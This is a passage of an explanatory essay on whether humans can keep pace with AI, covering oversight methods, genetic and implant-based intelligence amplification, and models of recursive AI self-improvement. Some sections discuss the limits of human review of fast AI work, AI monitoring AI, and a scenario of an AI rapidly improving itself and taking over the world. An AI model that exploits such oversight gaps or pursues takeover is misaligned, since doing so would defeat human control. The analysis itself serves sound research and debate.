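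Even if the prediction is right, it applies only to how persuasive an AI is in a single conversation. Suppose a human swindler and an AI each succeed with one person in a thousand. The swindler talks to 20 people a day and finds a victim every 50 days. A thousand copies of the AI, working at the same rate, find 20 victims a day. Whoever runs the AI can do a thousand times as much harm, even though it is no more persuasive than the swindler. Limited patience, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a minor human weakness, may be a large part of what limits fraud.

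### People who only approve what AI decides

The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that "people with AI" could include people who contribute nothing. Someone who copies a machine's answers, such as a chess player who accepts all of a program's moves, will never fall behind it, however capable it becomes. If that is all keeping up means, the claim is true but we learn little from it about human thinking.

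Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that most of the benefit of automation would disappear if a person had to approve every decision an AI made. The person would become a "rubber stamp", or a competitor with less careful methods would win. They call approving every decision an extreme form of oversight and think other forms will work better. A company can audit a system before using it and at intervals afterwards. It can monitor the system and call in a person only when something unusual happens. It can also give the system access only to what it needs, stop it automatically if it crosses a set limit, and make sure people can reverse what it does.

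Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of oversight to take up a growing share of human work. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring machines, programming them and dealing with breakdowns. They also expect more people to work on specification, or stating exactly what the AI should produce. This takes a lot of effort, as people who have paid another company to write software know.

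This reply is fairly convincing about control, since a company's directors can control its engineers without being better at engineering. But directing more skilled people is different from matching their skill, so accepting the reply means giving up much of the claim that people will keep up intellectually. Narayanan and Kapoor might not mind, because they think power matters more than intelligence.

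To keep control, people must still notice when an AI's work is bad, which is difficult when the AI works much faster than they do. Suppose an agent does a week's research in half an hour, as de Neufville describes, and a careful reviewer needs four hours to check it. The agent can finish eight pieces of work in the time it takes to review one. A reviewer who checked one piece in eight would soon find a common mistake but would usually miss a rare one. Software can help where a program can test the result, but it helps much less with a business plan.

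AI may also take over some of the oversight. The promising methods Narayanan and Kapoor list include language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that supervise more capable ones. Both could make AI safer, but they would leave less for people to do. AI could also help with specification by asking customers what they want and drafting the requirements. Customers would still have to choose, but they could do so without matching the AI's intellect if they knew what they wanted.

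Narayanan and Kapoor trust markets to preserve a larger role for people, because they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using. They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do whole tasks alone, but think the risks will deter them. This should work where mistakes are frequent and the company bears the losses, but less reliably otherwise, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want regulation to reinforce human control. Experiments can separately measure how much a reviewer improves a strong machine's work.

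### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani when the three founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think how fast society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They also want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, so that safety doesn't depend only on how well AI systems behave.

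Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want to protect existing professions and rules from AI. In medicine, their example, some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but they want to find out whether better methods and different regulation could speed up the trials.

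They summarise their worldview in four theses, none of which is that people using AI will be as capable as AI. They haven't withdrawn that claim, but their case for a gradual transition no longer depends on it. For example, even if a machine were far better than any doctor at finding new drugs, hospitals would still have to wait for the trials before using them.

The part of the restatement most relevant to human ability is what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced, which is one reason they doubt that AI will improve itself quickly. Much of the work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do is open-ended, including deciding what to ask for and judging whether the result is any good.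 If AI remains weak at this, people who use it will have plenty to add. But in April 2025 human judgment also looked well ahead in forecasting, and a year later the professionals' lead had almost disappeared.

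## Raising human intelligence by biology, training and brain implants

Besides building better tools, people have tried to improve the brain itself through teaching, mental exercise and drugs, and some now hope to do it through genes or electrodes. Nearly all the evidence comes from IQ tests and similar tests of thinking. IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

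### Schooling, brain training and drugs

Ordinary schooling has the best record of raising intelligence. People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but this is partly because cleverer children tend to stay longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. The original researchers had used three methods to separate the effect of schooling from the effect of being clever to begin with.

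| Comparison | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with more and less education who had similar scores when younger | 1.2 points |
| People before and after a government lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 points |

The 5.2 figure comes from children aged about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The 1.2 figure, which mostly concerns higher education, has a different problem, which is that a single test at age 11 is a noisy measure. If two children get the same score but one was having a bad day, that child is more likely to go to university and to do well later, whatever the university contributes. For this reason, *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) questions whether higher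 education raises intelligence at all.

Changes in schooling laws give the most convincing evidence, because children didn't choose the extra schooling. Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, in different districts at different times, and young men there scored about 3.7 IQ points higher on the army's test for each extra year. Across all such reforms, the gain showed no sign of fading by about age 70. But nobody knows whether the gains from many years add up, or whether they reflect better thinking in general or only particular skills that the tests include.

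Brain training has done much worse. Somebody who practises remembering sequences of letters gets better at remembering sequences, which psychologists call near transfer. Companies that sell brain training promise far transfer, an improvement in unrelated abilities such as reasoning. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled results from about 22,000 people who had trained their memory, played video games, or learned music or chess. The average far transfer appeared to be 0.12 standard deviations, but it fell to zero once Gobet and Sala corrected for unpublished failures and counted only studies whose comparison group had also done something engaging.

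Some drugs slightly improve thinking while they are active. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 47 studies of people who weren't short of sleep. Modafinil raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, which would be about 2 and 3 points on an IQ scale. Dexamphetamine had no measurable effect.

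Even these gains may not carry over to harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave people the same three drugs and asked them to pack the most valuable load they could under a weight limit, choosing from items of different weights and values. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but they packed less valuable loads than on a placebo. Those who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

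### Algernon's law

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute working on how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he dismisses brain training, drugs and most other popular methods as "weaksauce". One general reason he gives to expect little from them is Algernon's law, named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence soon collapses.

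According to the law, if a simple change to the brain made people cleverer and had no drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. So any change that makes people cleverer must either reduce the number of surviving descendants they have or be one that evolution couldn't produce.

Benson-Tilsen lists several ways around this. Some of the old drawbacks hardly matter now. A brain that used more energy was dangerous for people who often went hungry, but it isn't for people with a reliable supply of food. We might also accept drawbacks that natural selection works against, such as having fewer children. We can use metal wires and radios, which were not available to evolution. Natural selection also removes slightly harmful mutations slowly while new ones keep appearing, and people could select against them much more strongly.

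These are reasons to think that large gains are possible, but we can't tell from them which changes are safe. If a genetic variant that raises intelligence also raises the risk of mental illness, a reliable food supply doesn't remove that risk.

### Choosing between embryos

Genes are an easier starting point than drugs, because people already differ in them and researchers can see which variants go with higher test scores. A polygenic score adds up the tiny effects of thousands of these variants to make one prediction. According to King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores*, such scores explain about 12% of the variation in cognitive ability by early adulthood.

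Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out what parents could do with such predictions in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and then transfer an embryo to the womb. They can take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA, and transfer the one with the highest score. The expected gain over picking at random is roughly

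gain = i × 15 × √(share of variance explained) × √½

Here i is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. With ten embryos it is 1.54. The 15 converts this to IQ points. The correlation between the score and IQ is 0.346, the square root of 12%. The last term, 0.707, is the square root of one half, because siblings have half the genetic variance of unrelated people. The result is 1.54 × 15 × 0.346 × 0.707, or about 5.7 points.

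More embryos help less and less:

| Embryos | i | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 points |

The real gain is likely to be smaller. Parents who pass on favourable genes often also provide books and good schools, so a score predicts differences between families partly because it reflects the home. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* (2025) explains that such effects disappear when researchers compare siblings, who share a home. If the score's effect were three-quarters as large between siblings as between strangers, the 5.7-point gain would fall to about 4.2.

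IVF reduces the gain further, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses using 2016 predictors and data from two groups of patients. The expected gain fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. Today's predictors are much better, but having about five embryos is still more typical than having ten.

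Parents would also struggle to notice the difference. The essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates a gain of about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos, and notes that a person's IQ score changes by an average of 8 points when they retake a test within a month. Siblings also differ a lot for reasons the genetic score doesn't capture. If their IQs correlate at about 0.5, the child from the top-scoring embryo would have a higher IQ than the child from a randomly chosen one only about 65% of the time.

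The American company Nucleus Genomics projects a somewhat larger gain. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company's model explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability among family members. Nucleus expects a difference of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents would gain 7.2 points, the advantage over an average embryo, since hardly anyone would otherwise choose the lowest. The formula above gives 7.1 points for 19%, so the company's calculation is ordinary, but the 19% itself is in doubt. Nucleus tested its model on siblings of European ancestry, and nobody has followed children born after this kind of selection to see how they turned out.

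Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone could have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. The numbers support this conclusion. Evidence from compulsory schooling suggests that a gain of 5 IQ points is about what two or three more years at school would produce. Such a gain would not by itself make anyone more able than the most able people alive today.

### Repeated selection and editing

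Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger effects if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells, which are cells that can turn into other kinds. Laboratories could then breed embryos for several generations without anybody being born in between. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the technology in its present form, in 2009. It would work like this:

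1. Make a set of embryos, read their DNA and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm from different embryos to make a new set.
4. Repeat as often as wanted, then transfer an embryo to the womb.

By this formula, a second round of selection adds more than choosing from a larger batch. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only 3.5 points, while a second round with ten embryos would add about another 5.7, as long as the embryos aren't closely related and the score stays as accurate. Branwen thought that a dozen rounds might take about a year, but guessed that the first attempts would cost between $1 million and $100 million. The child would descend from many donors and might be only distantly related to the people who raised it.

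Benson-Tilsen wants to combine methods like these with gene editing, which changes DNA directly. Edits to the germline (eggs, sperm or early embryos) alter every cell of the child and pass to the child's descendants. He calculates that a genetic score explaining a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of one-third with IQ. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so by his calculation a genome ten standard deviations above average on the score should raise IQ by 10 × ⅓ × 15 = 50 points.

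This is a very long extrapolation. No one has ever lived with such a genome, so nobody knows whether thousands of small effects would keep adding up or start to interfere with one another. A gain of 50 points is also only 3.3 standard deviations, whereas Benson-Tilsen's goal is many people who are seven standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would have and no existing test could measure. The other 55 points would have to come from parents who were already exceptional or from better genetic scores.

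Editing is also difficult because a polygenic score relies largely on markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that affect a trait. These markers are good enough for choosing between embryos, which inherit long stretches of DNA whole, but changing a marker does nothing unless it is itself a cause. Each edit also risks damaging the DNA elsewhere. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a custom therapy to KJ Muldoon, a baby whose liver couldn't clear ammonia. Mother Jones (2026) describes the therapy as altering just two of the six billion base pairs in his genome. It corrected a known fault in a gene that scientists had studied since the 1970s. Raising intelligence substantially would require hundreds or thousands of changes, most of them to DNA that scientists understand less well.

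Benson-Tilsen considers the main bottleneck to be giving cells the right chemical marks on their DNA. These marks control which genes are active, and the body resets them when it makes eggs and sperm. A cell with a perfect DNA sequence but the wrong marks won't develop into a healthy baby. Researchers have made progress on setting the marks correctly in mice and rats, but they can't yet do it reliably in human cells.

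### Law and business in 2026

Mother Jones reports that Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all prohibit editing embryos for reproduction. China already prohibited it in 2018, when the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2025, new Chinese regulations made some manipulation of human reproductive cells possible under government oversight. The US Congress bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, so private investors decide which research gets done.

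Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, are working on embryo editing and say they want only to prevent disease. Preventive launched in 2025 with $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Jennifer Denbow, who researches reproductive technologies at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that she wouldn't take such companies at their word, because many of the people with money are ultimately interested in intelligence. However, a third company, Bootstrap Bio, which said openly that it was interested in modifying intelligence, closed for lack of funding.

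Companies already sell embryo selection. Nucleus charges a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF. The traits it predicts include intelligence, height and eye colour (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, 2026). In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog, the National Advertising Division, found that Nucleus hadn't shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. The company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had said in December 2025 that screening embryos with polygenic scores wasn't ready for clinical use. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, notes that scientists are divided.

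Demand may grow anyway. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease, although people approved more of screening for disease when asked in the abstract.

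### Brain implants

Implants would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, gave its first patient a device with 1,024 electrodes in 2024. Benson-Tilsen puts current implants at fewer than 10,000 connections and thinks a major improvement in someone's problem solving would probably take more than a million. Going from a thousand to a million requires three tenfold increases, each of which he expects might take several years of research. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which patients can tolerate with a thousand electrodes but perhaps not with a million.

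Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), gave a reason to doubt that connecting the brain to a computer would help a healthy person much. They estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although our senses take in around a billion. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other activities, including expert video gaming, and predicted that a person with an implant would communicate with a computer at about the same speed. A quicker connection doesn't help people who can't decide what to say any faster. It can still greatly help paralysed patients, who know what they want to say but can't type it.

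Benson-Tilsen is also sceptical of connecting brains to computers, because no one knows how to write a program whose signals a brain could use for thinking. He would rather connect parts of the brain to one another. About half of the human brain is white matter, the wiring that carries signals over long distances, compared with a tenth in rodents. This wiring evolved despite needing a lot of energy and space, so he infers that communication within the brain matters a lot for thinking. Electronic wiring would be faster and take up less room.

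The figure of 10 bits per second doesn't rule this out, because it measures what people do, not how much passes between parts of the brain while they think. A mathematician might need a lot of internal communication to find an idea that takes one line to write down. But the comparison with rodents is only weak evidence, because human brains differ from theirs in many other ways. No experiment has yet shown that extra wiring makes anyone cleverer.

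### Whether abler people would arrive in time

Vinge favoured amplifying people because it looked easier than building AI, but Benson-Tilsen has a more urgent reason. He believes that making superintelligent AI safe is as much a philosophical problem as an engineering one, and that nobody now alive can solve it in the time available. He thinks more money and more researchers like today's would hardly help, so humanity needs people who think much better.

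One objection to genetic enhancement is that children take a long time to grow up. Riccardo Zucco, replying to Benson-Tilsen's post *New cause area* (2026), wrote that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, while AI is advancing very quickly. Benson-Tilsen thinks 15 to 20 years is possible, since John von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about 20. Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic methods will be almost useless if AI with the full range of human abilities arrives within 15 years.

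His main reply, in a 2026 *FAQ* on the objection, is that nobody should be certain of this. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that such AI arrives, if it hasn't already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 12.9% after 40 years (0.95^40) and 7.7% after 50. If work done now means that enhanced people make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, it prevents a catastrophe in the roughly 5% of cases where AI would have arrived during those ten years. With a 10% chance each year, that share falls to about 1%, which he still considers very valuable when the alternative is extinction.

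The benefit shrinks quickly as the yearly chance rises, to about 0.01% at 20% a year. The calculation assumes that AI would be catastrophic without enhanced people and that they would definitely prevent the catastrophe, so the true figures should be lower.

Benson-Tilsen argues for keeping the yearly chance low because he thinks present AI is skilful mainly where it has many human examples to copy, and is still poor at forming new concepts. AI has found a faster way to multiply matrices, which counts against this, although machines can check their own results more easily in mathematics than in most fields.

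He also argues that governments may agree to pause AI development, and that someone would then need to use the extra time well. A pause would make genetic methods far more valuable, since they mainly need decades of time. Zucco would work on making AI safe before enhancing people, because safe AI could then help them develop enhancement much faster.

Some people who accept the timing objection would rather raise the intelligence of adults. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to do this on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he doubts this approach would be quicker without one. Researchers can learn about genes from millions of living people, but they would have to test each change to an adult brain on volunteers and wait months or years for every result. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's. His optimistic guess is that editing genes in adult brain cells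 could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations.

Smarter people might also make matters worse. Some of them would presumably work on building AI instead of making it safe, and Zucco fears clever people with bad intentions as much as he fears AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would reduce the danger overall, but he says he isn't sure.

### Consent, inequality and eugenics

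A child can't consent to having its genes chosen or edited, but nobody consents to the genes they are born with. Benson-Tilsen adds that parents could also choose genes for good physical and mental health. This defense works better for selecting embryos than for editing them, because selection doesn't change anybody, and the child would not have existed if the parents had chosen another embryo. Editing exposes a particular child to the risk of a mistake that the child's descendants may inherit.

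Inequality is a more immediate worry. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't. The advantage is currently a few points at best, probably less than rich parents can buy with good schools. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children and found that two years of schooling made more difference to intelligence than the inequalities associated with their polygenic scores. Larger genetic gains would change this. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap, legal and available to everyone, and Zucco suggests that charities could pay for it, but a method that starts at $1 million a family would take a long time to reach everyone.

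The word "eugenics" comes up in nearly every discussion of the subject. American authorities once sterilised mentally disabled people by force, and Nazi Germany murdered millions in the name of heredity. Defenders reply that governments did those things, whereas parents who use IVF choose for themselves. Benson-Tilsen opposes any policy that pays or pressures particular people to have or not have children. He avoids the word "enhancement" because it suggests that someone has decided which people are better.

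Not everyone in the business shares his caution. Jonathan Anomaly, who speaks for the embryo-selection company Herasight, worried in his 2018 paper "Defending Eugenics" about the "gene pool" because educated women were having few children. On the forum where Benson-Tilsen posted, one commenter objected that merely reopening the subject drives away people from groups that suffered under eugenics. Another, who writes as titotal, argued that an inventor's good intentions don't matter much because the inventor won't control how societies use the technology. Judging by history, if Bulgarians enhanced their children and Romanians didn't, Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferior.

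Benson-Tilsen answered that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from anyone else. He is right about embryo selection. If one group averaged 5.7 points more than another and both varied as much as people do now, a random member of the lower group would still outscore a random member of the higher group about 39% of the time. His answer fails for the kind of enhancement he thinks the world needs, because with the 50-point gain he hopes for, the member of the lower group would score higher less than 1% of the time.

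## The case that AI could improve itself very quickly

Genetic enhancement is slow partly because children have to grow up before they can help with the next improvement. An AI system could start work on its successor as soon as it was trained. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next round, though people may still take part. The argument that this process could quickly take AI far beyond human intelligence is more than sixty years old.

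### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpassed even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth).

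Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but an explosion doesn't necessarily follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If a new machine is twice as good at research as its predecessor but faces a problem three times as hard, it will take one and a half times as long to solve. Progress would then continue but get slower with every machine. An explosion requires machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Chalmers makes a similar assumption explicit in his proportionality thesis.

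*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a simple model from 1985 in which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed that AI systems took over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI systems would then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …), at which point speed would be infinite. But the model leaves out that making chips faster has taken more and more researchers and money. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the two effects would cancel out and every doubling would take two years.

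Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses an invented example to illustrate how AI could speed up its own development. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Its first two papers halve the computing power AI needs to run, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers it takes to double efficiency again.

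| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Time | Papers, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both cases. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, having twice as many researchers isn't enough, and progress slows. If it takes only one and a half times as many, progress speeds up, and all the doublings together would take no more than eight months, however many there were.

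### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who conceived the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected AI to improve itself very rapidly. In his scenario, an AI better than people at building AI would quickly build a better one, and within weeks or even hours the result might be able to take over the world.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky, and they argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson thought AI would change the world gradually, as farming and industry had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with gears, which led to steam engines, which led to railways. Many people made these inventions over decades or centuries, each building on earlier ones.

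So Hanson's history includes feedback too, but it was slow and no single inventor had much control over it. Both Hanson and Yudkowsky could find support in the past. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that each side write down a curve showing how much extra ability it expected from a given investment in thinking, and then say which curves history had already ruled out. He considered evidence from human evolution, faster chips and chess programs, but even this was open to interpretation. For example, he took the continued growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that extra brain tissue had become more useful for survival, but that growth didn't directly show how much intelligence the extra tissue produced.

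### A model of self-improvement

Economists already had an equation that could express such a curve. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research improves technology in a whole economy. Applying it to AI requires a measure of progress, usually algorithmic efficiency, also called software efficiency. This is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled.

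Let A be efficiency and L the amount of research labour. The speed of progress is then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much it helps to have more researchers at once. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.3 times as long as the last (2^0.4). Human researchers therefore have to keep growing in number just to maintain the pace.

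Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers depends on the available computing power, C, and on how efficiently each one runs, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, only A changes on the right side of the equation. Dividing both sides by A gives its percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as AI gets more efficient, because the additional AI researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of the research. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

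The usual summary of this comparison is r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. When r is above 1, AI progress in the model keeps speeding up even with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. When r equals 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate.

Take λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that lasts six months. The outcome depends on β:

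| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% less time | 15% more time |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Third doubling | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 35 months | 121 months |

With β = 0.4, the doubling times never add up to more than about 46 months, however many doublings there are, so efficiency becomes infinite at that date. This is called a finite-time singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes it would really happen. Physical limits, or something else the equation leaves out, would presumably prevent it. But the equation could still be accurate for most of the rise. In this example, efficiency has increased a thousandfold after 35 months and a millionfold after 43.

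Growth can also keep accelerating without a singularity. Ord gives the example dA/dt = kA × log A, which could apply if each AI researcher contributed slightly more as their number grew, because they benefited from one another's work. Efficiency would eventually grow faster than at any constant percentage rate, but it would always remain finite.

Ord's paper instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. In the two cases in the table, that makes r 1.2 and 0.8 rather than 1.5 and 0.75. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their other values aren't interchangeable.

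Even if r is below 1, AI could improve very quickly for a year or two. Eth and Davidson expect progress to speed up suddenly once AI can do all AI research, because a developer could run so many copies. In 2025 they estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that the doubling time might fall to a month or two. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later one takes 35% longer than the one before, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, the next doublings after that first month take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

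### Estimating r from past research

The equation describes research by people as well as by AI, so researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research behind them has grown. Eth and Davidson make a rough estimate for computer algorithms of all kinds. The typical kind became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of around 4, though they warn against putting much weight on it.

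They also collect Epoch AI estimates for particular fields, which range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem, with 1.4 for image recognition. Their own best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, because the older estimates leave out improvements such as better ways of using a model after training. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stays fixed.

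High returns would not be unusual for computing. In an earlier report, Davidson estimated that the cost of computing power had halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research, and about five times for AI chips. These figures may be too high. They also count spending on equipment as well as labour, which makes r higher than counting labour alone would.

More careful estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They used the number of published papers to measure research input in three fields of AI, and compared it with the growth of efficiency in each. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, and language models have the highest. Chan and colleagues give the ranges within which r has a 90% chance of lying, if the method is right:

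| Field | 90% range for r |
|---|---|
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 |

All three central estimates favour acceleration, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and then only just.

Ho and Whitfill themselves criticize these numbers. Papers on language don't include all the research that has improved language models. For example, many models use residual connections, a way of linking the layers of a neural network that came in large part from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

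They therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Over that period, efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, research computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the research input, then

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly on the threshold and about half the estimate from papers on language models. The true value could be higher, because OpenAI also learns from academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI.

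Past research also benefited from rapidly growing computing power, whereas the model holds computing power fixed. One of Ho and Whitfill's adjustments for this would divide every estimate by three, bringing them all below 1. But the size of the adjustment is disputed, and Whitfill and Wu (2025) got contradictory results from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

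### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how fast an explosion might be. They focus on software because a developer can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to manufacture. They also argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so it's reasonable to expect a large increase in researchers to speed it up.

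Even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, a fully automated research workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

The calculation itself is short:

1. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
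3. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate for training, nine doublings take about 17 months.

At the end of those 17 months, AI would make as much progress in five weeks as it now makes in a year.

This result holds only if AI is already doing all AI research when the 17 months begin and r stays the same while efficiency improves several hundredfold. It also requires that nothing else holds research back, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments or the time needed for training. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they conclude only that an explosion is possible. They think AI's contribution to research is still too small to start one, though probably not by much.

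The result also depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of research. The standard theory doesn't allow this, and Ho and Whitfill call it unrealistic. They couldn't estimate λ and β well separately, but they hope that the ratio between them is more reliable. The ratio is enough to show whether progress would accelerate. How soon it would do so depends on the difference, λ − β, which can vary a lot while r stays the same. Keeping r at Chan and colleagues' average of 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months gives these results:

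| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | About 370-fold |
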